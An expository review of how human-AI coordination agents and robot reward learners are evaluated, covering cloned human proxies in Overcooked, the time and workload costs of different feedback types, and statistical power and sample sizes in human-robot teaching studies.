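A clone trained on pooled recordings mixes the habits of different people. Suppose half the players always carry onions clockwise and half always anticlockwise, and nothing in the current situation shows which kind a player is. A clone that sees only the current situation will choose each direction half the time at every fork. In a game with ten forks, it will keep to one direction throughout about once in 500 games, although every recorded player always did. An agent that practises with this clone gains nothing from working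 out its partner's habits, because the clone has no lasting habits.

Training one clone per person would avoid the mixing, but Knott and colleagues couldn't collect enough games from each player. They instead trained 20 clones that shared the same pooled data and differed only in their random starting points. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) plotted games played by the 2019 clones next to games played by people and found that the clones covered only a narrow part of the human range.

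A proxy can be based on very little data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, split the 2019 recordings into 9 to 14 training games and 3 to 5 test games per kitchen. They fitted the held-out proxy to the test games alone, so the "human" in each kitchen is a blend of at most ten players. Several groups have tested their agents on clones trained on these same recordings, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than it looks, as with the reused crowd labels.

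### When an agent learns to suit the clone

Testing an agent with a held-out second clone gives limited protection against overfitting to the first, because both clones share the same type of network, the same inputs and, in the 2019 work, the same rule for getting unstuck. For instance, an agent might learn to leave room for a stuck clone's random moves, which would help with the held-out clone but not with a person.

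Because of this risk, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; not the Robometer group) leaves the proxy scores of clone-trained agents out of its main results. Its appendix shows that, with the held-out proxy, an agent that had practised with many generated partners ended up no better than a clone-trained agent. With people, it scored 91.1 in Counter Circuit, while the clone-trained agent scored 53.5. In a harder kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, the scores were 93.1 and 85.3, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.43).

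If the clone-trained agent had learned to exploit the proxy, that would explain the result in Counter Circuit, but nobody identified the habits it had picked up. The other agent had also practised with far more varied partners, which would help it work with people even if the clone-trained agent was not exploiting the proxy.

### Generating many partners

Liang and colleagues produced those partners with a generative model, which learns what kinds of player exist and can then invent new ones. An encoder $q$ reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises the player's style in 16 numbers, written $z$. A decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Training maximises

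$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ln p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a weight, unrelated to the rationality constant. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which must be a misprint.) The first term is behaviour cloning with a style attached. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve gives a plausible new player. The program draws one $z$ per game, so the partner's style lasts for the whole game and the agent gains by recognising it.

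The recordings can come from people or simulated agents. Liang and colleagues used three existing methods of making simulated partners. FCP uses self-play agents from several stages of training, MEP adds a bonus for variety, and CoMeDi favours agents that cooperate badly with one another. For each method, one agent trained with the original partners and another with partners from the generative model. Eighty people then played with the trained agents.

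| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, original | Counter Circuit, generated | Onions and tomatoes, original | Onions and tomatoes, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

In tests with the held-out proxy, the partners generated from the three simulated sources had been at least as good for practice as the original partners in every kitchen. People's scores differed in the same direction in all six comparisons, although the difference for MEP in Counter Circuit wasn't significant. With recorded people as the source, the generative model helped in one kitchen and perhaps hurt in the other. The plain clone was the best of the original practice partners in the harder kitchen, so a clone can be useful for practice even if its scores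 are misleading.

The agent that scored 91.1 and 93.1 used a generative model trained first on MEP's simulated games and then on a few dozen human games. The program sampled styles from around the human average. Liang and colleagues report that the agent beat the best earlier method by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other, but their results table shows leads of about 20% and 9%.

### Does the ranking survive contact with people?

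Yu and colleagues tested four methods with clones, scripted partners and 60 people. Their own method, HSP, trains an agent with partners that pursue hidden goals, such as avoiding onions. In Counter Circuit, MEP and HSP scored almost the same with clones, averaging about 110 and 107, but HSP was significantly better with people. This advantage had already appeared with a simple scripted partner that only put onions on counters, where HSP scored 107.5 and the next-best method 88.9.

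Yu and colleagues' two kitchens with tomatoes could not be tested with a cloned partner, because the human recordings came from onion-only games. In one of these kitchens, where onion soup is quicker to make, HSP scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that used only tomatoes, while no other method scored above 24. With people, HSP was the only method that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some. But when people preferred onions, HSP scored no better than the other methods. Testing with the scripted partner therefore revealed a real ability but greatly exaggerated how much it would matter on average.

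The ranking changes more in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026). Their agent chooses its actions based on its last five games with the same partner. They compared it with HSP, MEP and an agent that simply imitates good responses to simulated partners. The simulated test partners were trained agents with hidden preferences, so this comparison doesn't test cloned models. Thirty-six people played Coordination Ring, with eight games in a row for each agent.

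| Agent | Score with simulated partners | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Imitation | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP ranked first with simulated partners in the single kitchen but last with people. Its lead in simulation was well within the margin of error, so the first three agents were effectively tied, but nothing in the simulated results suggested that the imitation agent would beat HSP with people. The simulated partners were also the kind that HSP trains with, which may have raised its score. CooT, the agent that people scored best with, did have the highest simulated average across all five kitchens, though it did not rank first in the single kitchen.

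Zhang and colleagues found that their agent came first both with the held-out proxies, which were built from little data, and with 73 people in two kitchens. The agent had practised with varied partners in thousands of randomly generated kitchens, but never in the kitchens used for either test.

Across these studies, tests with simulated partners identified the best agent more reliably when it had a large lead than when several agents scored similarly. Their results were least reliable for agents trained with clones. But most of the human tests covered only one or two kitchens, and each study compared only four to nine methods, so a rank correlation would be a very rough guide.

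### From partner to teacher

Evaluation is easier in Overcooked than in reward learning because both players usually want to deliver soup and the game's score is a fair measure of success. A clone copies a person's actions but does not specify the goal behind them. If it acts as the teacher, its answers may look human, but the experimenter has no exact reward to compare with the learned one. With HSP's simulated partners, the experimenter knows the hidden rewards, but real people may not share them.

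A clone also imitates teaching that depended on how the robot behaved during the recordings. If people were correcting an arm that drifted to the left of a bell, the clone learns to push the arm to the right from those positions. A new learning method may instead make the arm stop short of the bell, which never happened in the recordings. A person would push the arm forward, but the clone has no example of that correction to imitate, so its response may be wrong. New methods tend to produce new failures. A clone is least reliable in these situations, which are the ones a test of a new method most needs to cover.

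People also teach differently as they learn about the robot. Participants in Thomaz and colleagues' study gave more rewards once they saw that rewards helped. A clone that takes only the current moment as input can't adapt in this way. A model with memory could, but only by copying how people reacted to the robots in its recordings.

For preference queries, the obvious way to clone a person is to train a network to predict which clip they will choose. If researchers fit this network with the Bradley-Terry model, they have trained another reward model, and a learner that assumes the same formula will learn from the clone unusually easily.

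Carroll and colleagues suggest keeping a clone current by regularly recording people playing with the latest agent and retraining the clone on the new games. In reward learning, this would mean asking people to teach each new version of the learner, which is much of the work the clone was supposed to save.

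## What does teaching cost a person beyond the number of questions?

Papers on reward learning usually measure people's effort by counting the questions they answer. This suits a scripted teacher, which answers every question equally fast. People take longer to judge long clips and close comparisons, and they take longer to give some kinds of feedback than others. A method that needs the fewest questions in simulation can therefore take the most time with people.

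### One score or three preferences

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the teacher scores whole episodes from 0 to 10. The learner stores the scores and can compare any two of them, so 400 scores give it up to 79,800 pairs to learn from. In tests with a scripted teacher and three runs per task, the method did at least as well as PEBBLE on two running tasks and two robot-arm tasks, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels.

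However, the labels cover different amounts of behaviour. A score covers a 300-step episode, while a preference covers two 50-step segments. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 400 scores for the cheetah robot. The table compares that budget with three times as many preferences.

| Feedback | Steps per label | Labels | Steps viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 300 | 400 | 120,000 |
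| Preferences | 100 | 1,200 | 120,000 |

Liu and colleagues gave PEBBLE three times as many labels and describe this as an advantage, but the extra labels only make the amount of behaviour the teacher views equal under the two methods. PEBBLE had a clearer advantage on the sweeping task, where episodes last 250 steps, so three preferences cover 50 more steps than one score. The scoring method therefore needs far fewer labels, but it reduces the teacher's viewing much less.

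Teaching time depends on decision time and screen layout as well as the number of steps viewed, so the layout can affect which method is faster. Suppose the clips play at 25 steps per second and a person needs three seconds to decide. A score then takes 15 seconds, and 400 scores take 100 minutes. A preference takes 7 seconds if the two clips play one after the other, so 1,200 preferences take 140 minutes. If the clips play side by side, a preference takes 5 seconds and the total falls to 100 minutes, the same as for the scores.

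Liu and colleagues built an interface for their test with people that also displays four earlier episodes with their scores, to help users score consistently. Under the same assumptions, a user who watched all four every time would need 63 seconds per score, or seven hours for 400 scores. Most people would probably just glance at them, but the paper doesn't report labelling times. It reports that about 300 human scores were enough to teach a robot arm to press a button. Those scores cover 90,000 steps of behaviour, as much as 900 preferences would, but nobody in the study taught with preferences for comparison.

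### Information per second

Researchers measure the information in an answer in bits. A perfectly reliable choice between two options gives one bit if the learner had thought both equally likely. Suppose one method asks questions worth 0.9 bits that take 12 seconds to answer, and another asks questions worth 0.6 bits that take 5 seconds. The first method yields 0.075 bits per second and the second yields 0.12.

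After 50 questions, the long ones have yielded 45 bits and the short ones 30, so a graph with the number of questions along the bottom will favour the long ones. But in ten minutes a person can answer either 50 long questions or 120 short ones, and the short ones then yield 72 bits. (These totals assume that no answer repeats what an earlier one revealed.)

The time a person spends waiting for questions can reverse the ranking of the two methods again. If the robot needs nine seconds to prepare each question, both methods yield about 0.043 bits per second, and with a longer wait the long questions yield more. Bıyık (2025), in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, points out that the robot must solve an optimisation problem each time it chooses an informative question. Choosing a batch at once shortens the wait, but the robot then can't use the answer to one question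 to choose the next in the same batch.

Bıyık also reports that people taught robots almost twice as fast, in elapsed time, when they commented in words on one attempt as when they compared two. A comment might ask for larger slices, for instance. People who commented had only one attempt to watch, and their choice of what to comment on gave the robot extra information.

Even when all clips are equally long, some comparisons take more thought. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Write $u$ for the difference in value between the options and $a$ for the amount of evidence the person requires. The probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

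$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The left formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 2a$. The right one approaches $a^2$ as the difference shrinks to zero. With $a = 2$ and time in seconds, the model gives these values:

| Difference in value | Decision time | Chance of picking the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 4.0 s | 50% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 s | 73% |
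| 1 | 1.9 s | 98% |
| 2 | 1.0 s | Over 99.9% |

People therefore spend the most time on the comparisons they answer least reliably. A more careful person, with a higher $a$, is more consistent but slower. The learner in this work is limited by time instead of by number of questions, and must stop when the person's total response time reaches the limit.

The 2024 model also learns from response times. If a person always picks the same option in each of two pairs, but takes one second for one pair and two for the other, the choices alone look equally certain, but the model infers that the faster preference is twice as strong. In simulations based on three existing data sets, adding response times made the learner better at finding a person's favourite option. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) also use response times to learn how strong a preference is.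 This is harder with robot clips, because the 2024 model assumes that each person takes a constant time to perceive the options, but the time needed to watch a clip depends on its length.

### Easy questions and hard ones

A robot that considers only its own uncertainty may ask questions people can't answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that knows only that its user wants a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. It splits the range in half by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would rule out half the possibilities, but people can't see the difference between the two speeds.

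They trace the problem to volume removal, a popular rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They proved that two identical clips get the highest possible score under this rule. Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which they write as

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, $q$ is the answer to question $Q$, and $\omega$ is the person's reward parameters. The formula subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain once the person's reward is known from the robot's current uncertainty about the answer. With identical clips, both terms are 1 bit, so the question provides no information. If half the candidate rewards predict one answer with probability 0.9 and the other half predict the opposite answer with probability 0.9, the question provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

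In the user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each rule, in random order, and rated how easy each choice was. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues did not compare learned behaviours on the real robot because computing its best path would have taken too long.

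A method that asks fewer but harder questions can end up with less information. Suppose it cuts the number of questions from 100 to 60, but people answer 75% of them correctly instead of 85%. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer that is 85% reliable gives 0.39 bits and one that is 75% reliable gives 0.19, so the total falls from 39 bits to 11. A perfect oracle would answer all 60 correctly, so a test with an oracle would show the 40% reduction in questions but not the loss of information.

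Information gain accounts for unreliable answers but not for the time they take. Bıyık and colleagues therefore let the robot subtract a cost from each question's information and stop asking when every question's cost exceeds its information. If the cost is time, someone has to set how many bits to subtract per second. At 0.02 bits per second, the robot in the earlier example would choose the 12-second question, which yields 0.66 bits after the cost is subtracted, over the 5-second one, which yields 0.5. At 0.05 it would choose the 5-second question, and at 0.13 it would stop. The rule is optimal as long as the cost of questions doesn't fall later, which could happen if people get faster with practice. Their main test of the rule used simulated users and a cost that favoured questions in which the clips differed mainly in one feature, rather than a cost based on time.

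### What does each kind of feedback cost?

Researchers often describe preferences as low-effort feedback. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested this with 144 online workers, half of whom taught a simulated spacecraft to land while the other half captioned images. Everyone answered five questions for each of four kinds of feedback. In the landing task, they flew the craft with the keyboard, gave a clip a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two clips, and marked the best part of a clip with a slider.

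Preferences took significantly longer than either demonstrations or thumbs-up answers, and people were less confident in them. People also rated preferences as more mentally demanding than thumbs-up answers. Marking part of a clip took the longest and required the most effort. Participants ranked demonstrations first among the four methods and preferences second. The demonstrations only involved four possible actions in a computer game, so these results may not hold for guiding a real arm with seven joints.

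Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (*INQUIRE*, 2022) built a learner that chooses the kind of feedback as well as the question. They assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a yes-or-no judgement of one clip. The learner picks the question with the highest ratio of information to the logarithm of its cost. The logarithm weakens the penalty for costly feedback, so the learner will choose a demonstration over a yes-or-no judgement if it offers 1.9 times as much information, even though it costs four times as much.

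Without the costs, the learner usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for preferences. With the costs included, it asked more yes-or-no questions. On average over four kinds of simulated problem, it then learned more for its total cost than learners restricted to one kind of feedback or an earlier method that always asks for demonstrations before preferences.

Fitzgerald and colleagues present the costs only as an example. No people took part, and the teacher was an optimal oracle. One of their test problems is a version of the same landing game, where the 2021 study found that people took less time to demonstrate than to compare. Costs based on those times would be lower for demonstrations than for preferences, but *INQUIRE* sets the cost of a demonstration at twice that of a preference. The learner also assumed that all four kinds of feedback were equally reliable, and Fitzgerald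 and colleagues suggest setting reliability separately for each kind in future work.

### Measuring time and workload

Response time is the easiest measure of burden to collect because the interface can record it automatically. A short time may mean that the choice was obvious or that the person clicked without looking, while a long one may mean careful thought or distraction. Response time also includes time spent watching clips, so part of the extra time for preferences in the landing study may come from showing two clips instead of one.

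Total session time includes the instructions and the waiting as well as the answering. Ten training rounds like those in the DAPPER experiments would take about two and a quarter hours, but the person would spend less than 12 minutes of that answering questions. Halving the number of questions per round would save the person under six minutes, unless it also reduced the number of rounds. However, measuring session time gives equal weight to waiting and concentrating, and waiting is a small burden if the person can do something else.

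Many studies measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. *Asking Smarter Questions* used it to compare 12 people who answered preference queries with 12 others who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm. Answering queries was clearly less physically demanding, with an average score of 3.8 compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm (p = 0.002). The study found no clear saving in mental work. Overall workload was 17.4 for the queries and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.205), and without the physical item the scores were 20.1 and 22.7.

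In the same study, the robot's explanations of what to look for significantly reduced participants' workload (p = 0.002), while better-chosen questions had no significant effect on it (p = 0.985). Participants still didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature. People may also mind questions that seem pointless. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that questions chosen to inform the robot can look arbitrary or misleading to the person answering them.

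Feedback from the robot can also add to the teacher's workload. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), 15 people demonstrated movements while the system signalled whether the robot could follow them. When participants traced a circle, touch signals alone increased effort and frustration, but combined touch and visual signals were less demanding.

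NASA-TLX scores are hard to compare between studies because researchers change the questionnaire. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares guiding a robot arm by hand with using a joystick or gestures, for example, uses five items, each rated from 1 to 7. People usually fill in the questionnaire after a block of the robot's questions, so it can't show which question was hard or when they got tired.

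People's ratings of how demanding feedback is do not always match other measures. Koppol and colleagues had participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when they are mentally busy. In the captioning task, people reacted fastest while marking parts of an image, the kind of feedback they rated most demanding. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks may have given people more opportunities to notice the circle.

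### Errors and people who leave

Fatigue affects a robot's learning mainly by making the teacher's answers less accurate. If a person's error rate rises from 10% to 20% during a session, the information in each answer falls from 0.53 bits to 0.28, so the person has to answer almost twice as many questions to give the same information. A simulated teacher with a fixed error rate therefore makes a long session look more productive than it would be with a real person.

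A rise in errors late in a session may reflect harder questions rather than fatigue, because the questions change as the robot learns and the later clips may be closer in quality. To check for fatigue, researchers could repeat some pairs at the beginning, middle and end, with the clips in a different order. This works even if nobody knows the person's true reward, since a tired person should contradict their earlier answers more often. But people also improve with practice, which can hide fatigue, and a person whose preference has changed will look inconsistent without having made a mistake. The 2021 study asked only five questions per kind of feedback, which is too few to show either effect.

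Dropout, the share of people who quit before the end, can reveal a burden that other measures miss, because people who quit don't fill in the final questionnaire. Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 workers and discarded partial and duplicate submissions, which left the 144, but they don't say how many people quit or what they were doing at the time. Paid workers also have a reason to finish a tedious session, whereas someone teaching a robot at home can stop after the tenth question. The robot then has to work with ten answers, even if the method needed more in simulation.

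## How many participants, and which ones, does a robot teaching study need?

Some people teach a robot better than others, so a study needs enough participants to separate the effect of a learning method from differences between the people who used it. Many robot studies recruit too few, and their participants often resemble the researchers.

### Two methods and 34 people

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new way of choosing questions works better than the old one. Each participant teaches a robot with both methods, in random order, and the researchers record how often each trained robot succeeds. The new method raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on average, and this gain has a standard deviation of 10 points across participants. The effect size $d$ is the average gain divided by its standard deviation, here 5/10 = 0.5, conventionally called a medium effect.

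Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. "Detects" usually means a p-value below 0.05, so that a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the methods were equally good. The usual target is 80% power, and the number of people it takes is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} + \frac{1.96^2}{2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. The last term corrects for estimating the spread from the sample. With $d = 0.5$ the formula gives 33.3, so the study needs 34 people, and an exact calculation gives the same number. With 12 people, the power is 35%.

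| Effect size | Everyone uses both methods | Two separate groups, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 199 | 788 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 34 |

Within-person designs need fewer people because a good teacher tends to do well with both methods, so general teaching skill largely cancels out when each person's two scores are compared. How much it cancels depends on the correlation between those scores. The two columns describe the same average gain only if that correlation is 0.5. If it were 0.8, gains would vary less between people and 15 participants would be enough to detect the 5-point gain. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) works through a similar case with an effect size of 0.46, which takes 152 people in two groups, or 40 if everyone tries both versions.

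A teaching study needs fewer participants if each one teaches with both methods. However, people who have just taught one robot know more about teaching when they start on the next. Randomizing the order spreads the benefit of practice evenly over the two methods, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if the old method prepares people for the new one better than the other way around.

### Why small studies exaggerate

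With 12 people, a difference is significant only if the observed effect size exceeds 0.64. The true effect in the example is 0.5, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least 27%. The average effect size among significant results would be about 0.9. With 34 people, the threshold falls to 0.35 and that average falls to just under 0.6.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Journals prefer significant results, so the exaggerated estimates are the ones other researchers read. A team that trusted the 0.9 estimate would calculate that 12 people were enough for its study, but the study would again have 35% power.

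A nonsignificant result from a small study is also hard to interpret. With 12 people in each group, the workload comparison in *Asking Smarter Questions* had 80% power only for an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so its nonsignificant result doesn't show that queries fail to reduce workload.

### Many labels from few people

A participant can answer hundreds of preference queries, which makes a small study look like a large one. But one person's answers resemble each other, since a lenient or confused teacher is often lenient or confused throughout. If $k$ teachers give $m$ labels each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same teacher, they tell us as much about people in general as

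$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. Ten teachers who give 100 labels each, with a correlation of 0.1, provide 1,000/10.9, or about 92.

A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme. If people agree with a script on 75% of pairs on average, this correlation means individual agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

| Teachers | Labels each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
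|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |

The ten teachers can provide at most the equivalent of 100 independent labels, no matter how many questions they answer. This limit applies to conclusions about people in general. A robot that only has to learn one owner's taste needs labels from that owner, and other people's labels may be useless.

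Training runs cause a similar confusion, because training many robots on one person's labels only averages out luck in training. Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points between people and another 10 between runs. With $k$ people and $r$ runs per person, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{10^2}{k} + \frac{10^2}{k\,r}}$$

With ten participants and one training run each, the standard error is 4.5 points. Training ten robots per participant lowers it to 3.3, about as much as recruiting ten more participants and training one robot for each (3.2). A researcher who analysed the 100 robots from ten participants as though 100 people had taught them would get a standard error of about 1.4 and be far too confident in the result. The extra runs are still worthwhile when they take little computation, but the participant must remain the unit of analysis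 if the claim is about people.

### Sample sizes in the field

Bartlett and colleagues reviewed the papers from two human-robot interaction conferences, HRI 2020 and RO-MAN 2019, and found 68 that reported experiments with people. Five reported a power analysis, and only three had used one to choose the sample size in advance. A study can have enough participants without reporting a power analysis, so this count is better evidence of poor reporting than of small samples.

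*Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) gives more direct evidence, using sample sizes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on one subject. Four of these gave a median sample size, ranging from 21 to 37 participants. In a fifth, on cognitive training with robots, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20. Most of the effects were small to moderate. A study with 29 people, the median for research on children's trust in robots, has 74% power to detect a medium effect if everyone tries both conditions, but only 25% if it splits them into two groups.

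Most of that research is about how people react to robots, and much less is about how people teach them. For reward learning, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues report in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that the studies they surveyed generally used fewer than 20 labellers, though they cite only three studies as examples. Luu and colleagues used four novices and Ghosal and colleagues used seven participants, which is consistent with that finding.

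Campos and Adorno (2024) are unusually open about what a small sample can show in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*. In their second experiment, 25 people rebuilt a sequence of coloured blocks from memory while a small humanoid robot helped. In one condition the robot only spoke, with sounds and text on a screen. In the other it also looked towards the right group of blocks and reacted with coloured patterns in its eyes. Everyone did an easy version with four colours and a difficult one with eight.

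The researchers considered a hypothesis strongly supported only if the whole 95% interval for the effect size lay above 0.1. To estimate power, they simulated 1,000 new studies from their own results and counted how often the simulated data met this standard. Power was 41% for errors on the difficult task, but it ranged from 0.5% for errors on the easy task to 90.3% for how efficient the difficult task felt. A study that measures several things therefore doesn't have a single power.

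The 41% means that an identical study would quite likely miss the chosen standard, not that the hypothesis is probably false. The same analysis put the probability that the extra signals reduced errors by more than a trivial amount at 96.7%. Even 41% may be too high, because the simulation started from the effect seen in these 25 people, and small samples can exaggerate effects. Bartlett and colleagues warn about a simpler version of this calculation, which treats the observed effect as the true one. The power it gives follows directly from the p-value, so it adds almost no information. Campos and Adorno's simulation allows for uncertainty about the effect, but it can't correct for a sample that happened to be unusual.

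### What happened when researchers tried again

Replications in this field are rare, and those Leichtmann and colleagues describe are discouraging. Ullman and colleagues doubted one of their own studies, which had 42 participants, so they repeated it with 200 people and the same robot, with 140 people and a different robot, and with 396 people online. Most of the original results did not reappear in any of the three replications, and the team concluded that its main finding was a false positive.

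In another project, teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico tested the same psychological effect with 47, 51 and 72 people. The effect held up, but two of the three teams lost the data they needed to test a further hypothesis about how people perceived the robot.

Not every failed replication counts against the original. One team replaced a real robot with a virtual-reality version and tested 38 people, so it could easily have failed because of low power or the change of robot. All this work concerns social reactions to robots, which may be harder to reproduce than an effect on what a robot learns, but small samples reduce statistical power in teaching studies too.

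### Who volunteers

A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to recruit, typically students, colleagues or the researchers themselves. Campos and Adorno's 25 participants had an average age of 27. All had at least started a university degree, 40% were partway through a doctorate, and 76% were familiar with robots. Leichtmann and colleagues found repeated complaints in meta-analyses about samples made up of students and of people from rich Western countries.

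Researchers are probably the least typical robot teachers, because they know what the learner can use and want the method to work. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast this motivation with that of crowd workers, who mostly work for money and may settle for quick answers. They also cite a study of language tasks in which the researchers agreed with paid workers on 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summary judgements. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so expertise doesn't explain all of the disagreement with paid workers. The percentages could be quite different for robot clips.

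Adding participants doesn't make a sample more representative if they all come from the same unusual group. If engineering students score 10 points higher as teachers than the public does, a study of 500 engineering students will give a precise estimate, but it will overstate the public's score by about 10 points.

### Do a teacher's characteristics predict their feedback?

Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, tried to measure which participant characteristics matter. They set up a screen in the atrium of a university building, offered snacks, and recruited 46 passersby. Participants answered 28 questions about their education, personality, trust in robots, and experience with robots and teaching. They then watched a simulated arm assemble a nut and prepare coffee. The robot paused after every 30 actions, and the participant had up to five seconds to rate it from −2 to 2.

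The researchers compared these 4,655 ratings with a reward function extracted from expert demonstrations. They counted a rating as accurate if it and the reward were both positive, both neutral or both negative. Average accuracy was 52%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points between people. We can use this spread to check the earlier formula. With 46 people, the standard error of the average is 1.6 points, the same as for about 970 independent ratings. The effective sample size is therefore about a fifth of the number of ratings collected.

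People with more robot experience tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), as did people with more education or a more relevant degree (0.16). Fang and colleagues consider any correlation above 0.1 notable. But with 46 people, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from about −0.04 to 0.50, which includes zero. A study would need about 123 people to have 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.25. Accuracy was also measured as agreement with a reward derived from experts, so people who know robots may have scored higher because they share the experts' view of good behaviour.

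Fang and colleagues found that a network given only the reward predicted a person's exact rating 32.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 55.8% when the network was also given the person's questionnaire answers. The researchers conclude that human characteristics help a simulator imitate real feedback.

The network could simply have learned how generous each participant was, without learning anything about how experience or personality affects feedback. Fang and colleagues split the ratings at random into training and test sets, so nearly everyone probably had ratings in both, and a set of 28 answers identifies a person almost as well as a name does. The reported significance (p < 0.001) doesn't rule this out, because the comparison was apparently between ten random splits of the same 46 people's data, and repeating the split doesn't add participants. Training on some participants and testing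 on others would settle the matter, and anyone can do this with the data Fang and colleagues released.

The study gives good evidence that people differ consistently in how they rate the same robot, but only weak evidence about which kinds of people give which ratings. Researchers therefore can't yet use a questionnaire to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

### In defence of small studies

Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, objects to making large samples a general standard. She was replying to a guide to experiments by Hoffman and Zhao, whose example study calls for 64 participants per condition. Many workplaces don't have that many employees, and a school class has 20 to 30 pupils. Sessions with so many people also tie up a robot, a room and assistants for a long time. Researchers who insist on these numbers will end up running laboratory studies with students and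 people who like new technology, and will learn little about anyone else. Fischer doubts that many laboratory results would apply to other people and settings, however large the sample.

Her point about the laboratory is good, but the figure of 64 per condition assumes a separate group for each method. If each pupil can teach with both methods, a class of 20 gives 56% power to detect a medium effect, and a class of 30 gives 75%. A field study of that size is well worth running, especially if another school repeats it.

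Small samples are also enough to detect large effects. If the new method helps nearly everyone, with an effect size of 1, ten people are enough. That may be why Bıyık and colleagues needed only 15 and 12 participants to show that information-gain questions were easier to answer. But it is hard to know in advance that an effect is large, because an earlier small study is a poor guide.

Some questions don't need a significance test. A team can learn whether people understand its interface by watching a handful of them use it. If a third of users would misread a question, a group of five participants has an 87% chance of including at least one who does. Bartlett and colleagues accept underpowered studies as a first step, or when the population is hard to reach, provided the researchers acknowledge the low power and keep their claims modest. They add an ethical limit, because a study that can't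 answer its question still takes up participants' time.

### Planning the sample and reporting the result

Researchers need an effect size to plan a sample size, but published estimates are likely to be too high, and pilot studies don't help much because estimates from a few people vary widely. It is often more sensible to base the effect size on the smallest gain that would be worth having. For example, if researchers would adopt the new method for a gain of 3 points, and this corresponds to an effect size of 0.3, they need 90 people. If they can recruit only 30, they know before they start that they can't rule out a useful improvement.

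Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. It matters in teaching studies because they measure many outcomes, including the robot's success, the learned reward, teaching time, workload and preference. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. A preregistered study names its main measure in advance, so researchers can't later choose the one with the best result. Leichtmann and colleagues report that few studies of human-robot interaction are preregistered, though the number has been growing.

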